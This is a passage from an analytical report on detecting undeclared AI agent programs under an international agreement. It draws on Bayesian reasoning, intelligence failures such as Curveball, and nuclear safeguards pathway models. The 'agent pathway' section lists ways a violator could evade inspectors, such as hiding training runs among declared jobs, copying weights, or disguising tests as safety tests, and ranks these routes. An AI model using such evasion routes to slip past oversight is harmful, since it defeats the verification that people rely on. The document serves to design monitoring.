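Some people would object that these calculations set the harm from a missed program far too low. If an agent program could cause a disaster on the scale of a war or a pandemic, stopping it would justify hundreds of wasted inspections. The threshold formula supports this argument. If only 1 in 1,000 undeclared programs led to a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected loss from missing a program would be $1 billion, and the threshold for a $2 million inspection would fall to 0.2%. Even before any test, every organisation on the list is more likely than that to have an undeclared program, so the agency should inspect all 300.

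High stakes are a good argument for many inspections but a much weaker one for many accusations, because they lower the threshold for acting without making any particular suspect more likely to be guilty. A false accusation against a rival state could also do great harm by ending the agreement and leaving everyone free to build agents. Drawing on experience with nuclear weapons, Panda and McKeon (2026) describe in *Trust, but P(verify)* how governments find it harder to set aside worst cases as the possible consequences grow. They think good verification should help governments avoid planning around such fears. The Soviet officers who collected signs of a nuclear attack for RYAN were also guarding against a catastrophe.

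The number of inspectors also limits how many programs the agency can visit. If it can do only 20 inspections a year and chooses the sites at random, it will visit an average of 0.2 of the 3 programs. Choosing only from sites flagged by the test that flags 60% of innocents would raise this average to 0.3, and using the test that flags 10% would raise it to 1.7.

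## When reports repeat or depend on one another

The translation company's 59% came from multiplying five likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the signs are independent given each hypothesis. Independence can fail in several ways. In double counting, the same report enters the file twice, for example when a supplier sends an invoice both to the agency and to a tax office that passes it on. In circular reporting, one original report returns through several channels and analysts mistake it for several confirmations. Distinct signs may also share a cause, as when a lawful product launch leads a company to buy practice environments, hire engineers and release new features in the same quarter.

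An analyst who recognises a copied report can delete it. Signs with a common cause need more care. Each is a real event and provides some evidence, but together they usually provide weaker evidence than the product of their likelihood ratios would suggest.

### Correcting the five-sign example

Bayes' rule can handle dependence exactly. After the first sign, analysts have to ask how likely each new sign would be under each hypothesis, given the signs they have already counted:

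posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × (ratio 2 given sign 1) × (ratio 3 given signs 1 and 2) × …

Suppose that 45% of toolmakers buy environments, 40% advertise for people who have trained agents, and 30% sell a product that can complete long office tasks. For agent programs, the figures are 90%, 60% and 60%. The signs are therefore 2, 1.5 and 2 times as common among agent programs, and these ratios multiply to 6. If the signs were independent, about 5% of toolmakers and 32% of agent programs would show all three. But toolmakers tend to do all three at once when they launch a product, so the full set might appear at 25% of toolmakers and 50% of agent programs, which gives a combined ratio of only 2.

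The informant's report may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the former employee never saw the team on the other floor, and inferred that it existed from a press story about the company's unexplained computing. The agency has already counted that computing as evidence, so the report adds nothing.

| Assumption | Combined ratio | Probability of a program |
|---|---|---|
| All five signs are independent | 144 | 59% |
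| Purchases, hiring and product behaviour share a cause | 48 | 33% |
| The informant was also repeating the press story | 6 | 6% |

Even 6% is above the 2% threshold at which an inspection seemed worthwhile, so the agency might still inspect the company. But if it can do only 20 inspections a year, the company would probably become a lower priority.

Dependence can also make signs stronger. A toolmaker might have a lawful reason to rent an unmarked building or to buy environments for unsupervised work. If lawful companies hardly ever do both, the two signs together are stronger evidence than the product of their likelihood ratios would suggest.

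### How much correlated signs are worth

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much correlation matters. If *n* signs are equally informative and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, they are worth as much as this number of independent signs:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The formula comes from averaging measurements. The average of *n* independent measurements has 1/*n* the error variance of a single measurement. If the errors have a positive correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, so the measurements reduce error only as much as a smaller number of independent ones would.

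Five signs with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 divided by 3.4, or about 1.5, independent signs. If each has a likelihood ratio of 2, analysts who assume independence would multiply the odds by 32 and raise a prior of 1% to 24%. The corrected multiplier is about 2.8, which raises it to less than 3%. Collecting more signs of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of 0.6, a hundred signs count as only about 1.7 independent ones.

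The formula uses the correlation among companies of the same type, such as toolmakers, not across all companies. It is exact for measurements with bell-shaped errors but only a rough guide for yes-or-no signs. By this guide, reducing the translation company's three signs from 6 to 2 implies a correlation of about 0.8.

Nobody has published such correlations for AI developers. A study of 20 toolmakers could estimate them only roughly. If it found a correlation of 0.6, the true value could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.8, so five signs might be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 independent ones.

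### When nobody knows the correlation

The same problem arises when robots share estimates of where something is. One robot's estimate may already include data from the other, and neither robot has a record of how much. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that combining the estimates as if they were independent makes the result overconfident, and recommends covariance intersection, which does not assume independence.

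The method works with precision, which is 1 divided by the error variance. For independent estimates, engineers add the precisions. In covariance intersection they take a weighted average instead. If estimates A and B have variances *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub>, and the weight *ω* is between 0 and 1, the variance *P* of the combined estimate is given by:

1/*P* = *ω*/*P*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *ω*)/*P*<sub>B</sub>

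*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives an example with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Adding the precisions would reduce the variance to 0.5, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. That is correct if the estimates are copies of each other, but if they are independent, it loses half the available precision. With ten independent estimates the loss would be 90%, because the variance would still be 1 when 0.1 was justified. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method is this pessimistic because it treats all data as totally correlated.

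Covariance intersection is more useful when the estimates are precise about different things. Suppose one robot locates a crate with a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and another robot does the reverse. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives a variance of 1.6 in both directions, which is better overall than either robot's estimate. Assuming independence would give 0.8 in both directions.

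An analyst could be equally cautious by counting only the strongest sign. For the translation company, this is the informant's report, which raises the probability to 7%. But an agency that always did this would gain almost nothing from all-source fusion, and it would still be vulnerable to liars. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) notes that covariance intersection is safe only if no estimate understates its own error, and a fabricated report understates its error.

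Analysts usually know something about how their signs are related, so they can use a less extreme method. They could group signs that might share an origin, count only the strongest in each group, and multiply the groups' ratios. For the translation company, purchases, hiring and product behaviour would form one group with a ratio of 2, and the computing and the informant would form another with a ratio of 8. The combined ratio of 16 gives a probability of 14%, a reasonable provisional figure until somebody asks the former employee about the press story. Engineers are still working on a similar problem. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, describe fusion with no knowledge of the correlation as a mature field, but fusion with partial knowledge as an active area of research.

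### Curveball

In October 2002, a joint estimate by American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. It relied largely on a claim that Iraq was making them in mobile plants. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no such weapons or plants. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) traced the mobile-plant claim almost entirely to one man.

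The man, codenamed Curveball, said he was a chemical engineer. According to the National Security Archive, he came to the attention of German intelligence at a refugee centre in 1999. American officers could not question him and received only summaries of his interviews. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) turned these into almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. It did not check whether he was reliable, because the officials responsible thought that was the analysts' job.

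Roughly 97% of the reports on mobile plants came from Curveball. Three other people had each provided one, and the estimate attributed the claim to multiple sources. One of the three had links to an Iraqi exile group, and the DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002. But the agency had not withdrawn his report, and analysts began using it again in July. Another took back his story a year after the estimate. At least two of the three reports that seemed to confirm Curveball's were therefore worthless.

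Analysts also thought other evidence supported Curveball. Some buildings were where he said they were, and American contractors confirmed that a plant of his design would work. A CIA officer who doubted him argued that knowing where the buildings were showed only that he had been to the site. A liar who knew the site and some engineering could have got both details right, so the likelihood ratio of such details is close to 1. Satellite pictures were a more useful check, and they counted against him. They showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up to deceive them.

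After the invasion of Iraq, soldiers found two trailers that the CIA took for mobile weapons plants. Curveball recognised parts in photographs of the trailers that were like those he had described. But analysts suspected the trailers largely because of his story, so he could hardly confirm their suspicion independently. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

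The apparent number of sources also misled people inside the CIA. In autumn 2002, a foreign intelligence official told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed that other sources supported the claim. The CIA did not interview Curveball until March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May.

The commission put most of the blame on analysts' strong assumptions about Iraq and some on how agencies handled the source. The two problems probably made each other worse. Analysts who already believe a claim have little reason to ask whether the latest confirmation is new, and each apparent confirmation strengthens their belief.

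### The Niger documents

The same estimate repeated a claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The claim relied mainly on three reports that a foreign intelligence service had sent the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002. One report contained what it called the "verbatim text" of an agreement to sell 500 tons.

In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the deal. The documents were forgeries, and the CIA eventually concluded that the three reports were based on them. An analyst who took the documents as independent confirmation of the reports would therefore have been wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, recognised the forgeries as soon as it reviewed copies. One document referred to a meeting on Wednesday, July 7, 2000, but that date was a Friday. State Department analysts had raised doubts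 in October 2002, but the CIA did not withdraw the three reports until April 2003.

Meanwhile the British government had published a similar claim about uranium from Africa, and President Bush cited it in his State of the Union address in January 2003. Listeners would have heard this as confirmation from a second government. Lord Butler's British inquiry examined the claim in its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). According to NNBW's *Inquiry says British Iraq intelligence "seriously flawed"*, the inquiry found that the claim came from "several different sources" and did not depend on the forgeries. But the CIA decided in June 2003 that without the forged documents it no longer had enough evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

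Butler may have been right, but outsiders cannot check. According to Lynne Jones, then a member of parliament, the British government said its evidence came from another government's intelligence service. The WMD Commission reported that a foreign service claimed to have corroborating information about the Niger deal but would not tell the United States who had provided it. Without the names, nobody can tell whether several sources each learned of the deal separately or all heard the same story.

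### Correlation neglect

People tend to ignore the shared origins of reports even when they know about them. Economists call this correlation neglect, and Enke and Zimmermann (2019) measured it in the laboratory in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. Participants estimated a hidden number from the readings of four computers, each independent and imprecise. One group of 47 people saw the four readings. Another 47 saw computer A's reading and messages from three intermediaries, each of whom averaged A's reading with one other computer's.

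For example, suppose computer A reads 100 and the other three read 60. The second group sees 100, 80, 80 and 80. The average is 85, but it counts computer A's reading two and a half times. Participants who knew how the intermediaries worked could recover the three readings of 60 and reach the correct average of 70.

Most participants in the group with intermediaries did not fully correct for the repetition. On Enke and Zimmermann's scale, 0 means full correction and 1 means treating every message as independent. The median was 0.68 in this group and 0.05 in the other group. When the researchers tripled the payments for accuracy, the median was still 0.65, and participants did not improve over ten rounds. By one statistical estimate, about 17% of people corrected almost fully and the rest very little. The error also persisted in an experimental market, where the median was 0.69.

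The study's participants were not professional analysts, and estimating a number is simpler than judging an intelligence file. Analysts also seldom know exactly who has copied whom, which makes their task harder. In a simpler version of the study's task, the median error fell to zero, so many people can correct for shared origins if the problem is easy to see.

### One leak, many AI reports

Circular reporting would be easy to miss in the search for agent programs because so much information about AI companies comes from the press. Suppose an employee tells a reporter that a company has secretly rented 2,000 chips. A newsletter quotes the story, and a research firm uses it to estimate that the company has 1,500 to 2,500 undeclared chips. An AI system then summarises all three and mentions "multiple sources". A former employee reads the summary and writes to the agency. If each of these five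 items had a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying the ratios would raise a prior of 1% to 71%, whereas counting only the original leak would raise it to 3%.

Even careful research can repeat a leak. For instance, Barber and Denain cite a press report for Anthropic's talk of spending $1 billion on practice environments. An analyst who counted both their study and the press report as evidence for that figure would count one report twice.

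A repeated story can still add evidence, because a journalist may have checked it. If a second newspaper would copy the story 60% of the time whether it was true or false, its article has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. If the newspaper prints only what its own sources confirm, it might run the story 40% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false, which gives a ratio of 4. Analysts therefore need to know whether a publication checks stories before repeating them.

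Estimates from separate groups can share data too. If three research groups calculate a company's computing capacity from the same chip sales figures, any mistake in those figures will affect all three estimates. Their agreement shows that the groups did similar arithmetic, but it is only weak evidence that the sales figures are right.

AI systems make these problems worse. An automatic summary may leave out where a claim came from, and later summaries may cite that summary as a source. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, also warns that informants could use language models to invent plausible stories and fake supporting documents. Two dishonest informants who had never met might tell similar stories because they had used the same model. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, expects human sources to become more valuable as AI floods electronic channels with false material, since an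 insider may know which calls or messages are real. But an agency would have to test an informant's reliability over time, which it cannot do with a single anonymous letter.

### Tracing reports to their origins

The simplest remedy is to ask, for every item, who first observed the event and how the information reached the agency. Analysts can record this origin separately from the document, then count origins instead of documents. For the translation company, asking the former employee "How do you know?" could lower the probability from 33% to 6%.

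Shared mistakes can reveal copying that nobody admits to. If three newsletters misspell a supplier's name in the same way, they probably have a common source. Dates help too, since an informant who comes forward the day after a press story may have learned of the matter from it.

Agencies also need records of origin to withdraw bad information. The WMD Commission found that American agencies had no electronic system for tracking which sources supported which finished papers. When the DIA declared the source linked to the exile group a fabricator, it did not attach the notice to his earlier report, so analysts had to remember that the notice existed. An AI agency could link each conclusion to its sources from the start, so that withdrawing one report would automatically flag every estimate that used it.

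Secrecy is the main obstacle to recognizing repeated reports between agencies. CIA reports often described sources too vaguely for analysts to tell whether a series came from one person or several. The CIA introduced fuller descriptions in September 2004. The commission also warned that intelligence services can worsen the problem by exchanging reports without revealing their sources. It thought this was one reason Western services had seemed to agree about Iraq.

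There are good reasons to keep sources secret. A CIA message warned that if Curveball's identity became known, the family he had left in Iraq would be killed. An informant in an AI company would usually face less danger, but could be easy to identify. If only three of the 40 people on a project have seen a certain log, revealing that the informant has seen it narrows the search to those three.

Agencies could instead give each source a permanent code number and use it in every report they share. Analysts elsewhere would then know that ten reports came from one person without learning who it was. But they could not tell from the codes whether two agencies were using the same person under different numbers, and anyone who read all ten reports together might work out the person's name.

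A small panel with access to the informants' names could solve the first problem by comparing the services' sources and telling analysts only how many separate origins a claim has. Rival governments would be reluctant to trust the panel with their informants' lives. The panel would also miss links that the informants concealed, such as a friend who had told two engineers the same story.

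## Network and pathway models from nuclear safeguards

Signs that share a cause are easier to identify when someone has already mapped the activity that produces them. The most complete map of this kind covers the production of material for nuclear weapons. In 1991, Iraq was found to have been running a large secret nuclear program that international inspections had largely missed, as Allison and Herzog (2025) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. The IAEA had concentrated on the sites that states declared. It responded partly by writing down the known ways of making weapons material and the traces each one leaves.

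### The Physical Model

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A state typically gets enriched uranium by mining ore, purifying it, turning it into uranium hexafluoride gas and spinning the gas in centrifuges, which separate out the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It gets plutonium by putting uranium fuel in a reactor and later extracting the plutonium chemically.

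The IAEA's Physical Model, first drafted in the late 1990s, describes these steps and the alternatives to them. It has a volume for each step, with chapters on the processes that could carry out that step (Reed and Feldman, 2021, *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA*). For each process, it lists equipment, materials and techniques that would indicate the process is present, including items that also have ordinary industrial uses. IAEA staff and outside consultants grade each indicator strong, medium or weak.

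Published accounts differ on what the grades mean. Reed and Feldman describe them as a measure of how specific an indicator is to one step. Renda, Kim and colleagues, in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, define a strong indicator as necessary and sufficient for an activity, a medium one as necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one as neither. That leaves no grade for an indicator that is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a finished carbon-fibre centrifuge rotor would nearly prove that a state was working on centrifuges, but a state could work on centrifuges without one by making its rotors from steel.

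Reed and Feldman would rate necessity separately, and would also rate an item's relevance to nuclear work in general. Uranium hexafluoride, for example, is used in several processes, so finding it does not show which one is under way, but it would always interest an inspector. They also object that the model mostly describes large plants in operation. A machine that winds carbon fibre into rotors is a sign of centrifuges, but inspectors would not find it on the floor of a working enrichment plant. An AI agency's list would also need to separate signs of development from signs of operation, since a developer buys practice environments long before an agent runs unsupervised.

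None of these grades is a likelihood ratio. A strong indicator of enrichment shows that somebody is enriching uranium, which may be lawful and declared. Inspectors become suspicious when the indicator does not match the state's declaration.

### Searching for paths

Acquisition path analysis uses the map to work out how a particular state could obtain enough material for a bomb. As Renda and colleagues describe it, analysts collect what they know about the state's nuclear industry, identify possible routes, judge whether the state could carry out each step, and estimate how long the whole route would take. They keep a route if it could produce roughly one bomb's worth of material within five years. The state might produce its own raw uranium, divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one or import material secretly.

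Renda and colleagues consider the time estimate the hardest part. During the Second World War, American engineers worked faster and did several steps at once, completing a project in less than half of the nearly two decades it would have taken in peacetime. Renda and colleagues also cite research suggesting that American intelligence has underestimated foreign nuclear programs by about five years, which is as long as the model's time limit. A route that analysts dismiss as too slow may therefore already be complete.

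Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016), reviewing proposed methods, likewise found that estimates of completion time were uncertain and open to bias. They described replacing human judgment with algorithms as contentious. The IAEA has since standardised part of the work. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) presents software that applies the agency's detection goals to every state in the same way and calculates the minimum inspection frequency and intensity needed to meet them.

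### A graph and a game

In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues automate the search and add a model of how a state chooses among paths. They draw a graph in which each point is a form of nuclear material and each line is a process that turns one form into another. Experts grade every line from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost, and the average of the three grades is the line's length. Software then lists every path from the starting point to weapons-usable material and adds up the lengths of the lines in each path.

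The next stage is a game between the state and the inspectors. The state's benefit *d* from completing a path is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of this one, so the most attractive path is worth 1. Getting caught costs it *b*. If *β* is the chance that nobody detects the path, the state can expect:

*d* × *β* − *b* × (1 − *β*)

If false alarms are ignored, a state that complies gets a payoff of 0, so it should expect to lose by cheating when the chance of detection is above *d* / (*d* + *b*). For the inspectors, an undetected violation is the worst outcome, followed by a detected violation and then a false alarm. The software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side could improve by changing only its own. It can find the cheapest inspections that make compliance the state's best choice by repeating this search with different budgets.

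The group later set *b* by working backwards from practice. The IAEA had regarded a 90% chance of detection as enough at the most sensitive declared plants, and 90% is exactly enough to deter a state from the most attractive path if the loss from getting caught is a ninth of the gain from success. The group then tested the method on an imaginary state with a complex civil nuclear industry, and the software found 2,060 paths. The shortest, secretly importing weapons-usable uranium, had a length of 2.33. Diverting ore and processing it in secret plants had a length of 6, so a 78% chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

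This trial shows that the method runs, but not whether its rankings are right, because the state was imaginary. *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) used a real agreement, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, as a case study. The results depend heavily on the chance of detecting a secret site, and there is still no established way to estimate that chance.

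Listner and colleagues suggest four ways to estimate the probability of detecting a secret site, and find problems with each. Analysts could assume that a full effort detects 90% of secret sites because it detects 90% of violations at declared ones, but nobody could check this. They could use Bayes' rule, but would need a prior for each state, and giving every state the same prior would be fair but unrealistic. They could count past successes and failures, but there are few cases, and the count would omit undiscovered failures. Finally, they could estimate the errors at each of five stages of intelligence work, from planning to reporting, but these estimates would be guesses. For example, if each stage missed 10% of cases, the whole process would miss 41%.

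The model also multiplies the chances of escaping notice at each step. If four steps each have a 50% chance of going unnoticed, the whole path has only a 6% chance. But if all four take place in one well-hidden building, the chance could be close to 50%. An AI agency that multiplied the chances this way would overestimate its ability to find a program concentrated in one place.

### A Bayesian network of proliferation

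A Bayesian network is a diagram that links variables by their probabilities and shows which observations share causes. Freeman's thesis at Texas A&M University, *Bayesian network analysis of nuclear acquisitions*, presents one built to predict how a state or terrorist group would try to obtain nuclear weapons. The user describes the organisation's motivations and key resources, and the network turns these into a prior probability for each pathway. As the user adds evidence, commercial software called Netica updates the probabilities. The network then ranks the likely pathways and gives a measure of the relative threat.

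In this network, motivations had more influence than resources on the choice of pathway, while resources had more influence on the chance of success. These findings describe the model, since they follow from the probabilities Freeman put in. Freeman tested the network on a few simple scenarios and found that its predictions agreed with intuition. This helps catch mistakes, but it is a weak test of accuracy because intuition probably shaped the inputs too.

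Freeman admits that the network cannot account for deception or an organisation running several weapon programs in parallel. Both limits would matter for AI, because a violator would be hiding its agents and might well be building a lawful tool at the same time. In *Pathways Analysis for State Proliferators*, Mella (2011) later expanded an earlier network to include export-controlled technologies with civilian uses, which is closer to the problem posed by chips and practice environments.

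### Explaining away

A small network shows how a lawful product affects what we can infer from a purchase. Suppose a watched company has a 10% chance of running an agent program and, independently, a 50% chance of developing a permitted tool product. If it is doing either or both, it has a 90% chance of buying practice environments. Otherwise the chance is 10%, perhaps because it wants them for research.

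Out of 1,000 such companies, an average of 550 would have an agent program, a tool product or both, and 495 of these would buy environments. Another 45 buyers would come from the remaining 450 companies. Of the 540 buyers, 90 would have an agent program, so a purchase raises the probability that a company has one from 10% to about 17%.

Suppose analysts then learn that the buyer has a permitted product. Of the 500 companies with such a product, 450 buy environments and 45 of those have an agent program, so the probability of an agent program falls back to 10%. If analysts instead learn that the buyer has no such product, the remaining candidates are 45 companies with an agent program and 45 with neither, and the probability rises to 50%. Statisticians call this effect explaining away. The agent program and the product are unrelated across all companies, but once analysts know that a company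 bought environments, evidence for one is evidence against the other.

The network can also help investigators choose what to ask about. Five-sixths of the buyers have a permitted product, so asking about it would usually return the suspicion to its initial 10%. In the other sixth of cases, the answer would triple the suspicion. For the translation company, this might mean asking to see the product that the environments were for.

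Networks can also handle signs that share a cause without needing a separate correction. Suppose the company also hires agent specialists, with the same 90% and 10% chances. Each sign alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, and multiplying the two ratios would raise the probability to 26%, but the network gives only 18%. Even a hundred more signs of this kind could not raise it much further, because they can only show that the company is building a tool, an agent or both.

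But explaining away can wrongly clear a company if the network leaves out an important link. A careful violator might launch a real tool as cover. Suppose that 80% of companies with an agent program have a permitted product, compared with 50% of other companies. Finding the product would then lower the probability of an agent program from 17% to only 15%, and finding none would raise it to 29%. The small network also assumes that a company doing both kinds of work is no more likely to buy environments than a company doing only one. In practice it would probably buy more, so analysts should record the size of the purchase and check whether the product accounts for all of it.

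### Invented probabilities

All the numbers in the small network are invented, and a realistic network would need many more. A yes-or-no sign with two possible causes needs four probabilities, one for each combination of causes being present or absent. With six causes it needs 64, unless analysts simplify. The small network does this by treating "either or both" as one case.

In a doctoral thesis on Bayesian networks for intelligence analysis, Carr found that people's beliefs about the importance of a piece of information depended on how they were questioned. Asking for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a purchase if there is an agent program, caused the least trouble. Carr would ask directly for likelihoods only from people who regularly work with ratios or uncertain information. This supports asking experts for the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio and having a computer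 divide them.

Analysts can repeat this calculation with different inputs (sensitivity analysis), as Zlotnick advised for simpler ones. The table shows the effect of changing one input of the small network at a time.

| Changed assumption | After a purchase | After a purchase, with no permitted product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 50% |
| Agent programs: 5% or 20% instead of 10% | 9% or 31% | 32% or 69% |
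| Permitted products: 20% or 80% instead of 50% | 28% or 12% | 50% either way |
| Purchases by companies with neither: 5% or 20% instead of 10% | 17% or 15% | 67% or 33% |
| Purchases by companies with either: 70% or 99% instead of 90% | 16% or 17% | 44% or 52% |

The rate of purchases by companies with neither an agent program nor a product hardly matters until analysts have ruled out the product, and then it matters about as much as the base rate. An agency with a small research budget should therefore decide which question it expects to answer before deciding what to measure.

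Changing one number at a time does not reveal errors that occur together or a missing link, such as the cover product. Analysts can also draw the network in several ways and compare the results. If a plausible change to the diagram moves the answer from 10% to 15%, they should report that range.

Some models use invented numbers only to organise an argument. Allison and Herzog compare the world's ability to detect nuclear programs, which they set at 50, with proliferators' ability to hide them, which they set at 20. They are interested in the gap and how fast it might change, and do not offer the index as a prediction. That is a reasonable use of invented numbers, but an official deciding whether to search a particular company needs more than this comparison.

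### The agent pathway

A map of the agent pathway needs to include ways to bypass each step as well as the obvious route. The entries below, like the earlier indicator list, come from reasoning about how developers work.

| Step | Obvious route | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Buy chips | Rent them, or take them from declared work |
| Base model | Train one | Download an open-weight model, or copy a declared one |
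| Environments | Buy them | Build them, or reuse those bought for a tool |
| Training runs | Use a secret site | Hide the runs among declared jobs, or start from a model that already has the skills |
| Testing | Let the agent work alone for long periods | Present the test as a safety test of a tool |
| Use | Put the agents to work inside the company | Run them abroad, or through a customer |

Most of the workarounds fit the IAEA's categories of diversion, misuse, secret production and import, but diversion works differently for software. Inspectors can find that uranium is missing from a declared store by weighing the contents. If a company copies a declared model's weights (its trained parameters) to another building, the original is still there and an inventory shows nothing wrong, though inspectors could still count chips.

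The pathway also has loops, because developers test an agent, find its weaknesses and train it again. Mummah (2025) describes Trailmap, a program that lists acquisition paths in simulated nuclear industries and can return paths with loops. Similar software could handle the agent pathway, but the pathway's lengths might change with each loop if early agents helped build better ones.

The table below applies Listner and colleagues' scoring to three routes. The grades are guesses, and the last column again assumes that the loss from getting caught is a ninth of the gain from success on the shortest path. The scores stop at testing because the company already has an agent by then.

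| Route | Computing | Base model | Environments | Training | Testing | Total | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything secretly | 2.33 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 8.33 | 59% |
| Adapt an open-weight model | 0.67 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 4.00 | 75% |
| Convert a declared tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 90% |

Based on these guesses, the secret data center that people tend to imagine is by far the least attractive route. Inspectors should worry most about declared toolmakers, which already have the chips, the model and the environments. This holds even if several grades are off by a point, but only for an organisation that can choose between the routes. A small rogue group has no declared tool to convert, so its shortest path would be to adapt an open-weight model.

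### A bottleneck that physics does not fix

Allison and Herzog explain that a state can assemble a nuclear weapon in a small laboratory, so monitoring has long concentrated on the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, which needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions. The final step of an agent program is also small and easy to hide, so inspectors would need to watch an earlier one, and computing is the obvious candidate.

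Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium for a bomb, but no equivalent law sets a minimum number of chips for an agent. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a project that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 31 in five years. A trained model also preserves the results of the computing that went into it, and people can copy it at almost no cost. Copies of open-weight models downloaded before a ban would still exist after it.

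The table of routes shows how quickly a path analysis could become outdated. If somebody published an open-weight model that already had the skills of an agent, a violator could skip the environments and the training. The length of that route would fall from 4 to 1, making it the shortest of the three, and the detection needed to deter it would rise from 75% to 90%. Because the formula compares every path with the shortest one, it would also lower the detection needed for building everything secretly, from 59% to 52%, although that route would be no harder than before. This could mislead inspectors into relaxing their checks on that route.

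Nuclear pathways change too. Allison and Herzog point to 3D printing of centrifuge parts and to AI models that could replace scarce experts. They expect these technologies to improve quickly for commercial reasons, while detection improves in bursts after crises. Stomps (2025), in *Evaluating Nuclear Fuel Cycles with Incomplete Knowledge*, also notes that a state's capabilities and the detectability of a pathway can change over the long term. But every pathway still requires fissile material, so nuclear analysts can keep the same basic map and revise it. An agency monitoring AI could hardly use a five-year limit, and might have to redo its analysis whenever a stronger open-weight model appeared.

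The probabilities in its networks would need the same revision. In the small network, confirming that a company has bought no environments lowers the probability of an agent program from 10% to about 2%. If companies with agent programs no longer needed environments and bought them no more often than companies with neither kind of project, the probability would stay at 10% whether or not the company was found to have bought any.

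## Structured techniques and whether they improve judgment

Intelligence analysts tend to use structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures meant to make their reasoning explicit and less biased. Few draw networks or multiply likelihood ratios. American agencies promoted these techniques heavily after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, and a 2004 law required them. An analyst can learn one in half a day without any mathematics, so a new agency looking for agent programs would probably be tempted to adopt them.

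### Four techniques

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what they are taking for granted and question each item. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, RAND, 2016) describes a CIA paper that did this for four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each one, the CIA's analysts weighed the evidence, asked what would follow if the assumption was wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was. In the translation company's file, one assumption worth questioning is that the former employee saw the team on the other floor.

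In devil's advocacy, one analyst makes the strongest case they can against the prevailing view. If everyone suspects the translation company, the advocate might argue that it is developing a lawful office assistant. The technique is weak because everyone knows the advocate is playing a part. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which it did not reliably make people reconsider and sometimes left them more confident in their original view.

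In a team A/team B exercise, two separate groups each build the fullest case they can for one of two rival explanations. The RAND researchers thought one CIA paper had avoided a bland compromise this way, but the paper did not make clear whether its analysts really disagreed. The exercise also takes twice the staff and can make two explanations look equally plausible when one is much more common.

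Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the best known and most tested of the four. Richards Heuer of the CIA set it out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Analysts list every hypothesis and all the relevant evidence, then draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. In the usual version, they rate how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). They remove items that do not help to distinguish the hypotheses, then add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely. Finally, they check whether this conclusion depends on a few items, report the conclusion, and list future observations that would change it.

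### Four explanations for one company

Suppose analysts now have more evidence about the translation company. It has bought more chips than its declared product needs, and its power use shows that most of them are running. It has recruited agent specialists through an agency that hid the company's name. Inspectors have seen a sample of its logs, in which a person approves every step. Analysts consider four explanations: an undeclared agent program, an ordinary permitted tool product, a secret but lawful commercial project, and chip stockpiling in case of a shortage.

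| Sign | Agent program | Permitted product | Secret lawful project | Stockpiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought extra chips | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Will not explain the purchase | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Most of the chips are running | +1 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Bought practice environments | +2 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Recruited agent specialists quietly | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Former employee alleges agents | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
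| Sampled logs show human approval | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−1** | **−2** | **−1** | **−5** |

The chip purchase and the company's silence about it fit all four explanations, so they don't help choose between them. Stockpiling is clearly the worst explanation, because a company that buys chips to store them does not run them. The agent program and the secret lawful project fit the evidence equally well, and better than the other two.

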